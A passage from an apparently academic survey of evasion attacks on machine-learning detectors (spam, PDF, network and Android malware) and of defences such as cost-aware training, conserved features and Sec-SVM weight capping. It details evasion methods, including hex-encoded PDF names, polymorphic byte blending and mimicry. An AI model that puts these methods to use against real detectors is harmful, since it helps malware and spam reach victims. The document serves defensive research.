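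To turn the ranking into a total, Chen and colleagues replaced Lowd and Meek's single cost per feature with two:

$$c(x', x) = \sum_j \left[\, u_j \max(x'_j - x_j,\, 0) + v_j \max(x_j - x'_j,\, 0) \,\right]$$

Here uⱼ is the cost of raising feature j by one unit and vⱼ is the cost of lowering it by one unit. In one version, every feature is scaled from 0 to 1, and a cost rated negligible is set to 1, low to 2, medium to 4 and high to infinity. Suppose a spammer lowers the hashtag count by 0.2, the number of domains by 0.1 and the number of countries by 0.05. With unit costs of 1, 2 and 4, each change costs 0.2, so the total is 0.6. Lowering the geographic distance has infinite cost, so it is impossible on any finite budget.

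These estimates of relative effort are informed guesses, not based on dollar figures, and they can go out of date if, say, abuse-tolerant hosting gets cheaper. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis and colleagues doubt that designers can reliably tell which features are harder to manipulate, and suggest that treating them all alike may be better in practice. Chen and colleagues are more optimistic. For classifiers with thousands of features, they propose ranking groups of similar features, or ranking a few important ones and giving the rest a common default.

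### Building the costs into training

Ranking features by how hard they are to imitate helps only if the classifier relies on the hard ones. Šrndić and Laskov could alter only about a third of PDFrate's features, but its decisions depended so much on those features that their malicious files scored far lower. In their mimicry attack, as Tong and colleagues describe it, they made 30 versions of each malicious file, each resembling a different harmless PDF, and kept the version that evaded best.

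Chen and colleagues tried to correct this during training. Their classifier combines many decision trees, each of which sorts items through a series of tests such as "does the chain contain more than five domains?" At each step, an ordinary training algorithm picks the feature and threshold that best separate the two classes. The cost-aware version makes this choice on the assumption that an attacker can shift every item's value for a feature, and can shift it further when the change costs less. For example, the assumed shift might be up to 12% of the feature's range if the cost is negligible, 6% if it is low, 3% if it is medium and zero if it is high.

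For each candidate threshold, the algorithm takes the items close enough to cross it, one at a time, and puts each on whichever side makes the separation worse. It then chooses the threshold that gives the best separation after these moves. Suppose one threshold separates six training items perfectly, but two of them could cross it, so under attack it gets only four right. Another threshold misplaces one item, but none can cross it, so it gets five right with or without an attack. Of these two, the algorithm chooses the second. Since no item can cross a threshold in a high-cost direction, tests on costly features lose less of their apparent value, and the trees should tend to rely on them more.

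The researchers trained on about 296,000 tweets and tested on about 127,000. They measured the average minimum cost of evasion for an attacker who knows the whole model, using the costs of 1, 2, 4 and infinity. For comparison, they included an earlier training method that assumes the attacker can change every feature by the same amount.

| Assumed attacker during training | Accuracy | Legitimate tweets blocked | Average cost of evasion |
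|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| By cost: 8%, 4%, 2%, 0% | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| By cost: 12%, 6%, 3%, 0% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| By cost: 32%, 16%, 8%, 0% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |
| Same for all: 3% | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same for all: 5% | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| Same for all: 10% | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

Chen and colleagues' headline result is the model in the third row, which costs 10.6 times as much to evade as the ordinarily trained one. The model in the second row looks like a much better tradeoff, because it costs 9.9 times as much to evade and blocks about 1,460 of the roughly 71,000 legitimate tweets in the test, compared with 2,900 for the headline model and 630 for the ordinary one. Assuming a much stronger attacker made the results worse in every respect.

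The last two rows complicate the case for ranking features at all. The models that treated all features alike were the most expensive to evade, even by the researchers' own cost-aware prices, but they also blocked far more legitimate tweets. So the ranking seems to help mainly by letting the defender block fewer legitimate tweets for a given amount of protection.

Some of the 10.6-fold difference may come from the size of the model, because the ordinary model had 30 trees up to 8 levels deep, while all the others had 150 trees up to 24 levels deep. The absolute cost is also still low, since 0.106 is equivalent to a spammer moving one negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range.

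### From feature values back to a real file

Cost-aware training still treats an attack as a change to a list of feature values, and the changed list may not correspond to any real file. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, note that removing content from a malicious PDF isn't feasible and that adding content can change several features at once. For example, Tong and colleagues point out that adding an object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker may be unable to add the object and also make the file smaller.

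An attacker with imperfect knowledge faces another complication. A substitute classifier is reliable only in regions where it had training data. Elsewhere it may give an item a reassuringly low score that the real classifier doesn't share. Biggio and colleagues therefore have the attacker minimise

$$\hat{g}(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i \in \text{legitimate}} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

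while staying within a maximum distance of the original item. The first term is the substitute's score. The second rewards closeness to the n legitimate items the attacker has collected, with k a function that shrinks with distance, h setting how quickly it shrinks, and λ setting how much the closeness counts. When λ is zero, the attacker simply tries to get the lowest score. A larger λ makes the attack more likely to work on the real classifier but usually requires more changes. Hiding the model can thus force the attacker to imitate legitimate items more fully, and expensive features matter more when that happens.

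Features that are hard to invert may still be unsafe, because an attacker can evade a classifier without working out which file would produce a desired set of feature values. EvadeML, a program by Xu, Qi and Evans that Tong and colleagues used as their main attack, does this by trial and error. It starts with a malicious PDF and randomly deletes, inserts or swaps objects to make 48 variants. It opens each variant in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records whether the malicious behaviour still occurs, and gets the variant's score from the classifier. The most promising variants become the starting point for the next round, for up to 20 rounds, so the attack needs fewer than a thousand variants per file.

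Tong and colleagues ran the EvadeML attack on 100 malicious PDFs against several detectors. SL2013 checks a PDF for 6,087 structural paths, each a chain of references from the document's root to one of its objects, and it resisted 16% of the attacks. Its successor Hidost, which merges equivalent paths into 961 features, resisted 2%, as did a reconstruction of PDFrate with 135 features. But EvadeML needs the classifier's scores, so a detector that returns only labels would be harder to attack this way.

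Tong and colleagues converted PDFrate's counts and sizes into yes-or-no features, which record only whether each value is zero. This version resisted all 100 EvadeML attacks, which they call a great surprise, and it still separated ordinary malicious and harmless files almost perfectly. A plausible explanation is that an attacker can change a count or a file size by adding harmless content, while turning a "yes" into a "no" means removing every instance of something. However, a stronger mimicry attack, which copied the harmless files that the classifier rated as most harmless, had more success.

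### Features that malware can't drop

Tong and colleagues went on to look for features that an attacker can't change without losing the malicious function. They call these *conserved* features and found them by experiment:

1. Take a working malicious PDF, delete one object and open the result in the sandbox. If the malicious behaviour survives, the corresponding feature isn't conserved.
2. For each remaining feature, replace the object with one from a harmless PDF and test again. If the behaviour survives this time, drop the feature from the list.
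3. Repeat for many malicious files and combine the lists. Keep a feature unless at least three times as many files could do without it as needed it. When a feature goes, so do the features that depend on it.

Only 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features passed, along with 7 of Hidost's 961 and 4 of the 135 in the yes-or-no version of PDFrate. About half of them concern JavaScript, which many malicious PDFs use to run their code. Others are ordinary, such as the path to the document's pages.

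An ordinary feature selection method would not have found this list. When the researchers used a standard penalty to reduce SL2013 to its eight most useful features, only three of them were conserved. The method included all eight conserved features only when the researchers let it keep 510. It selects features that help identify malicious files, and these aren't necessarily hard to imitate. Many malicious PDFs have no author name, for instance, so the author field helps to identify them, but only because attackers haven't bothered to fill it in. Every PDF has pages, so a path to the pages does little to distinguish malicious files, even though the attack can't work without it.

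A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features resisted every EvadeML attack, but it was a poor detector. With the threshold set to block 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones. A detector that checked only for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false-alarm rate.

Attackers could also get around the conserved features. In a *reverse mimicry* attack, the attacker inserts a malicious script into a harmless PDF. Some of these files placed the script at an unusual path that SL2013 and Hidost didn't include among their features, so the detectors missed it. Tong and colleagues also designed an attack on the PDFrate reconstruction. The PDF format allows any character in a name to appear as a hexadecimal code, so they wrote "/JavaScript" as a string of codes. PDF readers still recognized the name, but the program that computed the features didn't. The detector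 that used only conserved features caught none of these files.

Both attacks left the malicious script in place and exploited the software meant to detect it. The malware can't work without the script, but a conserved feature like this helps a classifier only to the extent that the feature extractor can detect it. A detector built around a few such features therefore needs an extractor that reads files exactly as the victim's software does.

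Tong and colleagues had better results when they kept all the features and used the conserved ones to make simulated attacks more realistic. They repeatedly attacked a classifier in simulation and retrained it on the results. When the simulated attacks could change any feature, the retrained SL2013 resisted 62% of EvadeML attacks and Hidost resisted 70%. When the conserved features were held fixed, SL2013 resisted 87% and Hidost 100%. The yes-or-no version of PDFrate, retrained in the same way, resisted 98% of the attacks that used hexadecimal names, although these attacks disguised the features that had been held fixed in the simulation. Tong and colleagues find this surprising, and they leave open how much the exact choice of conserved features matters.

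### Blending into network traffic

An attacker often controls most of the bytes in network traffic, and few of them have to take a particular value. Some intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm when a packet deviates from it. PAYL, an early example by Wang and Stolfo, recorded how often each byte value occurred in normal packets of a given length. It caught many worms of its time because their code used bytes that rarely appear in normal requests.

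*Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, 2006) showed how to defeat such a detector. The attacker has already broken into one computer that communicates with the target and knows what kind of detector protects the target. The attack has three steps.

1. Record normal traffic to the target and compute the same byte frequencies as the detector.
2. Encrypt the malicious code by substituting bytes, and pad it with normal-looking data. The most common byte in the malicious code becomes the most common byte in normal traffic, the second most common becomes the second most common, and so on. Padding corrects the remaining differences.
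3. Add a short program that removes the padding and reverses the substitution once the packet has arrived.

Finding the substitution that needs the least padding can be very hard, but simple matching by rank works well enough. In principle, the attacker needs only one normal packet that wouldn't itself set off an alarm, because an attack packet with exactly the same byte frequencies must also pass.

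Some bytes must appear in every copy for the exploit to work, like the conserved features of a PDF. Fogla and colleagues point out that these bytes may be too few and too common in normal traffic to serve as a signature. High-speed detectors also have little time per packet, so they tend to use simple statistics that an attacker can match.

Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, in *Anagram*, responded by making the detector sensitive to the order of the bytes. Rearranging bytes doesn't change how often each one occurs, but it does change which sequences of five consecutive bytes a packet contains. Anagram stores every distinct sequence that it sees in normal traffic, without counting how often it occurs. It then scores each new packet by the share of its sequences that are new:

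$$\text{score} = \frac{N_{\text{new}}}{T}$$

A packet of 1,000 bytes contains T = 996 overlapping sequences of five bytes. If 249 of them never occurred in training, the score is 0.25. Anagram also keeps a second list of sequences from known attacks, which raise the score further.

Ignoring the counts made the detector much better, because there are so many possible sequences that no realistic amount of traffic gives reliable frequencies for most of them. Wang and colleagues trained Anagram on 90 hours of traffic to a university web server, tested it on another 72 hours, and checked whether it caught six real attacks. The table gives the percentage of normal packets that raised a false alarm when the threshold was low enough to catch all six.

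| Length of sequence | With frequencies | Seen or not seen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bytes | 30.4% | 0.021% |
| 5 bytes | 0.089% | 0.006% |
| 7 bytes | 0.31% | 0.009% |

Moving from three-byte sequences to five-byte ones cut false alarms by more than two thirds, even without frequencies. Short sequences had trouble partly because of one attack, on a web forum, whose three-byte sequences were all common in normal traffic. The extra complexity helped only up to five or six bytes, after which overfitting set in and false alarms rose again. Of the distinct seven-byte sequences in the training data, 39% occurred only once, compared with 20% of the three-byte ones, so a detector that uses longer sequences needs more training traffic to cover most of what is normal.

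Wang and colleagues report that Anagram resisted the blending attack that had defeated PAYL. But its score is the fraction of a packet's sequences that are new, so an attacker can lower it by padding the packet with normal sequences. If 100 of a packet's 400 sequences are new, the score is 0.25. Adding 1,600 normal sequences lowers it to 0.05.

To counter this padding, Anagram picks several parts of each packet at random and scores them separately. If one part contains 400 sequences, including 80 of the new ones, it scores 0.2 despite the padding. An attacker who doesn't know which parts Anagram will score has to make every part of the packet seem normal. This protection depends on keeping the choice of parts secret, not on the features, so an attacker who learns the choice can put the padding in those parts. The defender can then choose new parts, which is easier than finding new features.

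The longer sequences depend on the safer assumption that a new attack must contain some data the application has never received before. This is reasonable for an exploit that relies on unusual code, but less so for an attack that uses only ordinary commands. Six known attacks are too few to show how often the assumption fails.

### What an attacker can add

So far the expensive changes have mostly been removals. Android apps show how much an attacker can achieve without removing anything.

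Drebin, an Android malware detector, represents an app by the presence or absence of certain strings. Some come from the app's manifest, a file that lists its components and the permissions it requests. Others come from its code, such as calls to sensitive functions or the addresses of websites. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis and colleagues assume that an attacker can't remove anything from the manifest, since the app may need it to work. An app can't send text messages, for example, unless it requests permission to. The attacker can remove features from the code, such as by encrypting a web address and decrypting it when the app runs, but this is risky. Hiding a function call may introduce other suspicious calls, and Android closes an app if a mistake leaves its code inconsistent.

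Adding features is much easier, because extra permissions don't interfere with anything the app already does, and an attacker can insert a web address in code that never runs. A designer can make this last trick harder by counting only code that the app can reach, since the attacker then has to alter the working parts of the program.

Manifest features are hard to remove, but a detector that uses only these features can miss more malware. Demontis and colleagues used Sec-SVM, their method for limiting the weights, to build one detector from manifest features alone and another from both manifest and code features. Each used 10,000 features. The manifest-only detector caught markedly less malware, even when nobody was attacking it. The best detector that used both kinds of features caught more than 96% of malware while blocking 1% of harmless apps, and the Sec-SVM detector that used both did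 only slightly worse.

Restricting the detector to manifest features didn't help against ordinary obfuscation either. The researchers ran malware through DexGuard, a commercial tool that scrambles an app's code but leaves the manifest mostly intact. The manifest-only detector typically caught less of the scrambled malware than the full Sec-SVM detector did, even though the intact manifest should have given it an advantage. Code features were easier to change, but they carried information that the manifest lacked, and enough of it survived the scrambling for the full detector to do better.

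The mimicry attack in the same study exposed a more basic limit. The attacker collects some malware and some harmless apps and estimates a weight for each feature k from how often it occurs in the two groups:

$$\hat{w}_k = p(x_k = 1 \mid \text{malware}) - p(x_k = 1 \mid \text{harmless})$$

The attacker then adds features that are typical of harmless apps and, where possible, removes features that are typical of malware, starting with the largest differences. This attack doesn't require knowing the classifier's weights, and with few changes it was less effective than attacks that used them. After many changes, however, malware and harmless apps had nearly the same distribution of features, even though the attacker hadn't removed any manifest features. Demontis and colleagues conclude that no learning method could then separate the two groups satisfactorily, so evening out the weights wouldn't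 help.

They changed only the feature lists and didn't build working apps with hundreds of additions, which would be much harder. The result still shows a weakness in the common advice to use features that attackers can't remove. An attacker who can't remove the evidence against a malicious item can still outweigh it by adding evidence in the item's favour, as the spammer in the toy example did with the word "meeting". The signs of a legitimate item therefore have to be hard to acquire as well, like a signature from Microsoft. If they are easy to acquire, the classifier can give no credit for them. Chen and colleagues mention similar work by Incer and colleagues, in which adding features can never make an item look more harmless.

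## Training a classifier to spread its weight across features

Designers often can't tell which features an attacker will find hard to change, or can't find enough of them to build a good detector. They can still try to make the attacker change more features. Suppose two filters use the same ten features, each either present (1) or absent (0). Both have a bias of −5 and flag any item that scores 0 or more.

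| | Weights | Evenness | Deletions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 4, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Second filter | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 6 |

An item with all ten features scores 5 under both filters, so the attacker has to lower its score by more than 5. Under the first filter, deleting the features with weights 4 and 2 is enough. Under the second, each deletion lowers the score by only 1, so the attacker has to delete six features.

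Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, define *evenness* as

$$E = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|}{d \, \max_j |w_j|}$$

for d features. This is the average absolute weight divided by the largest one. It equals 1 when all the weights have the same absolute size and 1/d when only one feature has any weight. For the first filter it is 10/(10 × 4), or 0.25.

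The second filter's advantage depends on the item. An item with only the first five features scores 3.5 under the first filter and 0 under the second, and deleting one feature can get it past either filter. An item with only the first two features scores 1 under the first filter, which flags it, and −3 under the second, which lets it through unchanged. Lowering the second filter's threshold could catch such items, but would also flag more harmless ones.

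The advantage also depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who deletes features from the ten-feature item in random order needs 5.7 deletions on average under the first filter, and always six under the second. So uneven weights are a serious weakness only if the attacker can find or guess the heavy features. Spammers usually can, since they can guess that a word like "pills" counts heavily toward spam without seeing the filter's weights.

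Evenness can also be a misleading guide to robustness when an attacker can change features in only one direction. Demontis and colleagues tested several classifiers on malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords and an attack that could only add keywords. One classifier had lower evenness than an ordinary support vector machine (SVM) but withstood the attack better. Demontis and colleagues attributed this to the evenness measure, which counts every weight, including those that an attacker who can only add keywords can't exploit.

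### Training against the worst deletion

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) assumed that an opponent could delete up to K features from each item after training, and trained the classifier to find the weights that would do best under the most damaging deletions. They were concerned with more than spammers, because features can also disappear without an opponent. Pixels in a camera die, and a word like "hurricane" may mark spam in the training data and then disappear from later spam.

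Their method modifies the SVM, which chooses weights by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C \sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i\, g(x_i)\right)$$

Here g is the score, and yᵢ is +1 for a malicious training item and −1 for a legitimate one. The second sum is the *hinge loss*. An item adds nothing to it if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise adds more the further its score falls short of that. C sets how much this loss counts relative to the penalty on large weights.

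The modified version replaces each item's loss with its loss after the worst deletion:

1. For each feature j of item i, compute yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, the feature's contribution to the correct answer.
2. Delete the K features with the largest contributions. Call the sum of those contributions sᵢ.
3. Compute the hinge loss of what remains, which is max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ) + sᵢ).
4. Choose the weights that minimise the total of these losses plus the usual penalty.

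When K = 2, the worst deletion from the malicious item with all ten features lowers its score under the first filter by 6, to −1, so the loss is 2. Under the second filter, the worst deletion lowers the score by 2, to 3, and the loss is zero. An ordinary SVM's loss, which is calculated without deletions, is zero for both filters on this item.

The difficulty is that the worst deletion depends on the weights, and the weights are what the algorithm is looking for. Globerson and Roweis got around this by writing the sum of the K largest contributions as a minimum:

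$$s_i = \min_{z}\left[\, Kz + \sum_j \max(0,\; y_i w_j x_{ij} - z) \,\right]$$

For the first filter and K = 2, setting z = 2 gives 2 × 2 + (4 − 2) = 6, which equals 4 + 2. Since this is a minimum, the algorithm can search for z and the weights together. The whole problem becomes a single convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently without getting stuck in a poor local solution.

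However, the program needs a separate variable for each pair of training item and feature. With 20,000 emails and 20,000 words, that makes 400 million variables. Globerson and Roweis considered the method feasible for thousands of items and thousands of features.

They tested the new method on SpamBase, a public set of 4,601 emails with 57 features, and on a private set of 5,000 emails from one researcher's mailbox, with 185 features. On each, they trained on only 50 emails, used 200 to choose settings and tested on 300, with up to 50 features deleted. On SpamBase, the new method made fewer errors than an ordinary SVM even with no features deleted. They suggest that the data may have shifted over time, or that the SVM overfitted its 50 training emails. On the private set, the new method did better than the SVM for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, neither method did better than always guessing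 the more common class.

These tests gave the defence an advantage, because Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each level of deletion, using held-out emails with the same number of features deleted as in the test. A real defender doesn't know in advance how many words spammers will disguise. The best K can also be lower than the expected number of deletions. In a similar test on handwritten digits, the best K for telling 4s from 7s with 50 missing pixels was about 25, because pixels deleted at random do less harm than the worst-case deletions.

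The method guards against the worst deletions from legitimate emails as well as spam, which is too pessimistic because senders of legitimate emails aren't trying to get blocked. But it is too optimistic about spammers, because it doesn't guard against words they add.

### Averaging and reweighting

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, took a cheaper approach, which changes the data that an ordinary training algorithm sees and leaves the algorithm alone. One of their methods is averaging:

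1. Pick several random subsets of the features.
2. For each subset, set all other features to zero in the training data and train a linear classifier on the result.
3. Average the weights and biases of these classifiers.

The result is still a single linear classifier, so it takes no longer to run than an ordinary one. Leaving out a strong feature during training is meant to give weaker ones more weight. Suppose a classifier gives "pills" a weight of 4 and each of four weaker words 0.5, but gives each weaker word 1.5 when "pills" is left out. If half of the subsets leave out "pills" and, for simplicity, all of them include the weaker words, the average weights are 2 for "pills" and 1 for each weaker word. Averaging therefore reduces the weight of "pills" from eight times that of a weaker word to twice.

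The other method reweights each feature in inverse proportion to its importance:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and record how important each feature is, for example by its absolute weight.
2. Multiply each feature by a factor that is small for important features and large for unimportant ones.
3. Train again on the rescaled data.

Rescaling works only because training penalizes large weights. Without that penalty, the second classifier could cancel the rescaling by using larger weights. If the designer multiplies a feature by a factor s, the classifier needs a weight of w/s on the rescaled feature to have the same effect as a weight of w on the original, so the penalty changes from w² to (w/s)². Suppose s is one divided by the feature's original weight. The penalty for keeping the same effect then rises from 16 to 256 for a feature whose weight was 4, and falls from 0.25 to about 0.06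 for a feature whose weight was 0.5. Training therefore moves weight from the first feature to the second.

Inverse reweighting can cause overfitting through features that started with almost no weight. Some of them are weak but genuine signs of spam, and others are noise. The method makes it easier for the classifier to rely on both kinds, so the designer has to limit how large the reweighting factor can grow. Averaging carries less of this risk because each classifier still gives weight to a weak feature only if it proves useful in training.

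### Bagging and random subspaces

Averaging over random subsets of features was already a standard way to improve accuracy, called the *random subspace method*. In 2010, Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested whether it also made spam filters harder to evade. They compared it with *bagging*, which varies the training items instead of the features. Bagging draws a random sample from the training set with replacement, so some emails appear several times and others not at all. It trains a classifier on the sample, repeats this many times and averages the results. A feature that looks very strong in the full data may look weaker in some of the samples, which could lower its average weight, but this was only an intuition.

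They used a public collection of 75,419 emails from 2007, about two thirds of them spam. In one set of experiments the features were 20,000 words, and in the other they were 549 of the tests in SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter that checks for things like malformed headers and adds up the weights of the tests an email triggers. For both, they trained on 20,000 emails and tested on the next 20,000. They combined 5, 10 or 20 classifiers, which were either SVMs or logistic regression models (another standard way to train linear weights).

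The table shows the most even of the ensembles of 20 for each method. Accuracy is a percentage of the highest possible score, averaged over thresholds that block up to 10% of legitimate mail. Evenness here is an older measure, from 0 to 1, that uses all the weights, not only the largest and the average. On this scale, the first of the two ten-feature filters would score 0.40 and the second 1.

| Features | Weights | Accuracy without attack | Evenness (older measure) |
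|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Single logistic regression | 99.4% | 0.31 |
| | With random subspaces | 99.6% | 0.34 |
| | With bagging | 99.7% | 0.35 |
| Words | Single SVM | 99.3% | 0.23 |
| | With random subspaces | 99.2% | 0.25 |
| | With bagging | 99.7% | 0.27 |
| SpamAssassin tests | Single logistic regression | 98.4% | 0.20 |
| | With random subspaces | 97.7% | 0.29 |
| | With bagging | 98.3% | 0.21 |
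| SpamAssassin tests | Single SVM | 98.3% | 0.15 |
| | With random subspaces | 96.8% | 0.43 |
| | With bagging | 98.5% | 0.16 |
| SpamAssassin tests | Set by hand (default) | 97.4% | 0.60 |

Biggio, Fumera and Roli then simulated an attacker who knew all the weights and changed the most heavily weighted features first. Bagging made the word filters more robust in every case. Random subspaces helped the logistic regression filter slightly when the ensemble had more than five members, but never helped the SVM, although they sometimes made its weights a little more even.

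For SpamAssassin the results were reversed. Random subspaces nearly always made the filter harder to evade, while bagging made little difference. Only nine of the 549 tests were very good at identifying spam, and these came from a text classifier built into SpamAssassin. A classifier trained with all nine puts most of its weight on them. With random subspaces, each classifier is trained on a random 30% of the tests, which includes fewer than three of the nine on average, so the other tests have to contribute more. Bagging doesn't have this effect because every classifier is still trained with all nine. When no small group of features dominates, as with the words, random subspaces have less to correct. This explanation fits the results, but two sets of features from one email collection are weak evidence for it.

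SpamAssassin's developers adjust its default weights by hand because they don't trust learned weights to be robust. These default weights were by far the most even. They were less accurate than either single classifier but much more robust against the fully informed attacker. The best random subspaces matched that robustness once the attacker changed many features.

The default weights lost their advantage when the attacker knew less. The researchers tried a partly informed attacker, whose ranking of the features they had scrambled by swapping random pairs, and an uninformed one, who changed features in random order. The default weights did about as well as the learned ones against the partly informed attacker, but worse against the uninformed one. This is roughly what one would expect from the two filters with ten features, since deleting features at random takes almost as many changes under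 uneven weights as under even ones.

The attacker's knowledge made a much larger difference than bagging or random subspaces did. With the logistic regression word filters, whether single or combined, the fully informed attacker had to change fewer than 20 words to reduce the accuracy score to 80% of its maximum. The partly informed attacker had to change more than 60, and the uninformed one more than 400.

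*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) points out that ensemble methods were designed for accuracy, so the combined model may still depend on a small subset of the features. It gives the example of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, trained on SpamBase. Any extra evenness in the weights is a side effect, and the designer has little direct control over it.

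### Capping the weights

Sec-SVM, the method from *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, gives the designer that control. Its derivation starts from how much damage a single change can do. Suppose an attacker changes K binary features of a malicious item x and gets x′. Each change lowers the score by at most the absolute weight of that feature, so

$$g(x) - g(x') \;\le\; |w_{(1)}| + \dots + |w_{(K)}| \;\le\; K \max_j |w_j|$$

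where w₍₁₎ is the weight with the largest absolute value, w₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. Dividing by K shows that the average drop per change can't exceed the largest absolute weight. So the minimum cost for continuous features with equal costs, the score divided by the largest absolute weight, is a lower bound on the number of changes here too. For the item with all ten features, that means at least 5/4 changes under the first filter, which rounds up to two. Under the second filter, five changes would bring the score exactly to zero, which the filter still flags, so the attacker needs a sixth.

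The designer should therefore keep the largest weight small. Halving all the weights and the bias would halve the largest weight without changing any decision, so the attacker's job would stay the same. The hinge loss rules this out by penalising any malicious training item that scores below 1. If no single feature can contribute much, the classifier can reach that score only by using many features at once.

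Sec-SVM therefore minimises the same quantity as an ordinary SVM but restricts every weight to a fixed range, known as a *box constraint*:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_i \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_i\, g(x_i)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j^{\text{lb}} \le w_j \le w_j^{\text{ub}}$$

Adding the largest absolute weight to the penalty would have a similar effect. The researchers preferred a box constraint because it can limit each feature's weight differently, depending on how an attacker can manipulate that feature. Both versions keep the problem convex.

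The training algorithm is *projected gradient descent*. It repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error and puts any weight that has left its range back at the nearest limit:

1. Start with random weights inside the box.
2. Pick one training item or a small random batch, and find the items that aren't on the correct side of zero by at least 1.
3. Compute the gradient. For each weight this is the weight itself minus C times the sum of yᵢxᵢⱼ over the items found in step 2. For the bias it is minus C times the sum of yᵢ over the same items.
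4. Subtract the gradient times a step size from the weights and the bias. The step size shrinks as training goes on, and at each step the algorithm tries several multiples of it to find one that works well.
5. Set any weight above its upper limit to that limit, and any weight below its lower limit to that one. The bias has no limits.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the quantity being minimised hardly changes.

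Suppose the current weights are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.3, the bias is 0, C is 1, and every weight has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The algorithm picks a malicious item that has the first two features but not the third. Its score is 0.2, which is below 1. The gradient is (0.4 − 1, −0.2 − 1, 0.3), or (−0.6, −1.2, 0.3), for the weights and −1 for the bias. With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 0.7, 0.4 and 0.15 and the bias becomes 0.5. The algorithm then cuts the first weight to its limit of 0.5, and the item scores 1.4. The first feature can't contribute any more, so if the item still scored below 1, the second would have to make up the difference.

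As the designer tightens the limits, more weights sit exactly at a limit. The resulting model uses many features, some of them redundant, so it needs more memory and time than a model whose weights are mostly zero. Its decisions are also harder to explain. The researchers chose the limits by measuring accuracy with and without simulated attacks.

### The Drebin experiment

The main test of Sec-SVM used Drebin, the Android malware detector, with 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. The researchers labelled an app malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and harmless if none did. In each of ten runs, they picked 60,000 apps at random, trained the detectors on half of these, set aside the other half for attackers who had to train a substitute detector, and tested on the remaining apps. Drebin produces more than a million features from these data, but the researchers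 kept only the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between malicious and harmless apps.

The paper compared Sec-SVM with Drebin's ordinary SVM and with an average of 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features. The strongest attacker knew all the weights and changed the features with the largest absolute weights first, adding those with negative weights and removing those with positive ones. The attacker could not remove features in the app's manifest.

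With the threshold set to block 1% of harmless apps, it took two changes to reduce the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60% and fifteen to reduce Sec-SVM's to the same level. The researchers describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement, but the ratio is 7.5. Sec-SVM's detection rate also fell more gradually as the number of changes grew, both for this attacker and for one who had to work from a substitute.

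The largest absolute weights were about 2.5 for the ordinary SVM, 1 for the average of 50 SVMs and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. Averaging therefore spread the weight, and the averaged detector did slightly better than Sec-SVM without an attack. But its largest weight was still about twice Sec-SVM's, so an attacker could gain more by changing a single feature.

The researchers also identified the features the attack changed most often. Against the ordinary SVM, the attack mostly added features, most often a call that reads the text of an SMS message. Only 2.4% of malware contained this call, and adding it made an app look harmless. The call accounted for 0.25% of the total weight, 25 times the average for a feature, so the SVM's evenness was at most about 0.04.

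Against Sec-SVM, the attack mostly removed features, because the chosen limits allowed larger weights for signs of malware than for signs of a harmless app. One such feature was a call that looks up the phone's network operator, which 46% of malware contained. Removing code is riskier than adding it, so the fifteen changes may have been individually harder to make as well as more numerous. The network operator call still had about four times the average weight, which puts Sec-SVM's evenness at no more than roughly 0.25, about the same as the less even of the two filters with ten features. A large gain in robustness evidently didn't require nearly equal weights.

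Fifteen changes out of 10,000 possible ones is still few if each is easy, and an experiment on feature lists alone can't show how much work the changes would take. Later attacks on Sec-SVM did build the altered apps. The researchers call the performance against well-informed attackers a possible limitation. They recommend frequent retraining and varied sources of training data to keep attackers from learning too much about the detector.

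### Nonlinear models

Spreading weight evenly across features carries over only partly to nonlinear models, because they have no single number per feature to cap. The effect of changing a feature depends on the item's other features, whereas in a linear classifier it is always given by the feature's weight.

An SVM with a *kernel* scores an item by its similarity to training items, which allows a curved boundary. Globerson and Roweis left kernels as an open challenge, since deleting a feature changes the similarities. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* suggests, as future work, using the kernel to compute new features and then training a linear classifier with capped weights on them. This would limit the effect of each new feature. But changing one word or permission in the original item could alter many of the new features at once, so the cap wouldn't directly limit what the attacker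 gains from that change.

Researchers from the same group studied nonlinear SVMs in *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* (2016), with tests on spam and malicious PDFs. They again recommend choosing the penalty for linear classifiers to suit the attack. They find that the choice of kernel is crucial for nonlinear classifiers, and that adjusting the kernel's parameters and making some errors count more than others can improve security further. The aim here is to enclose the legitimate items more tightly, rather than to spread weight across features.

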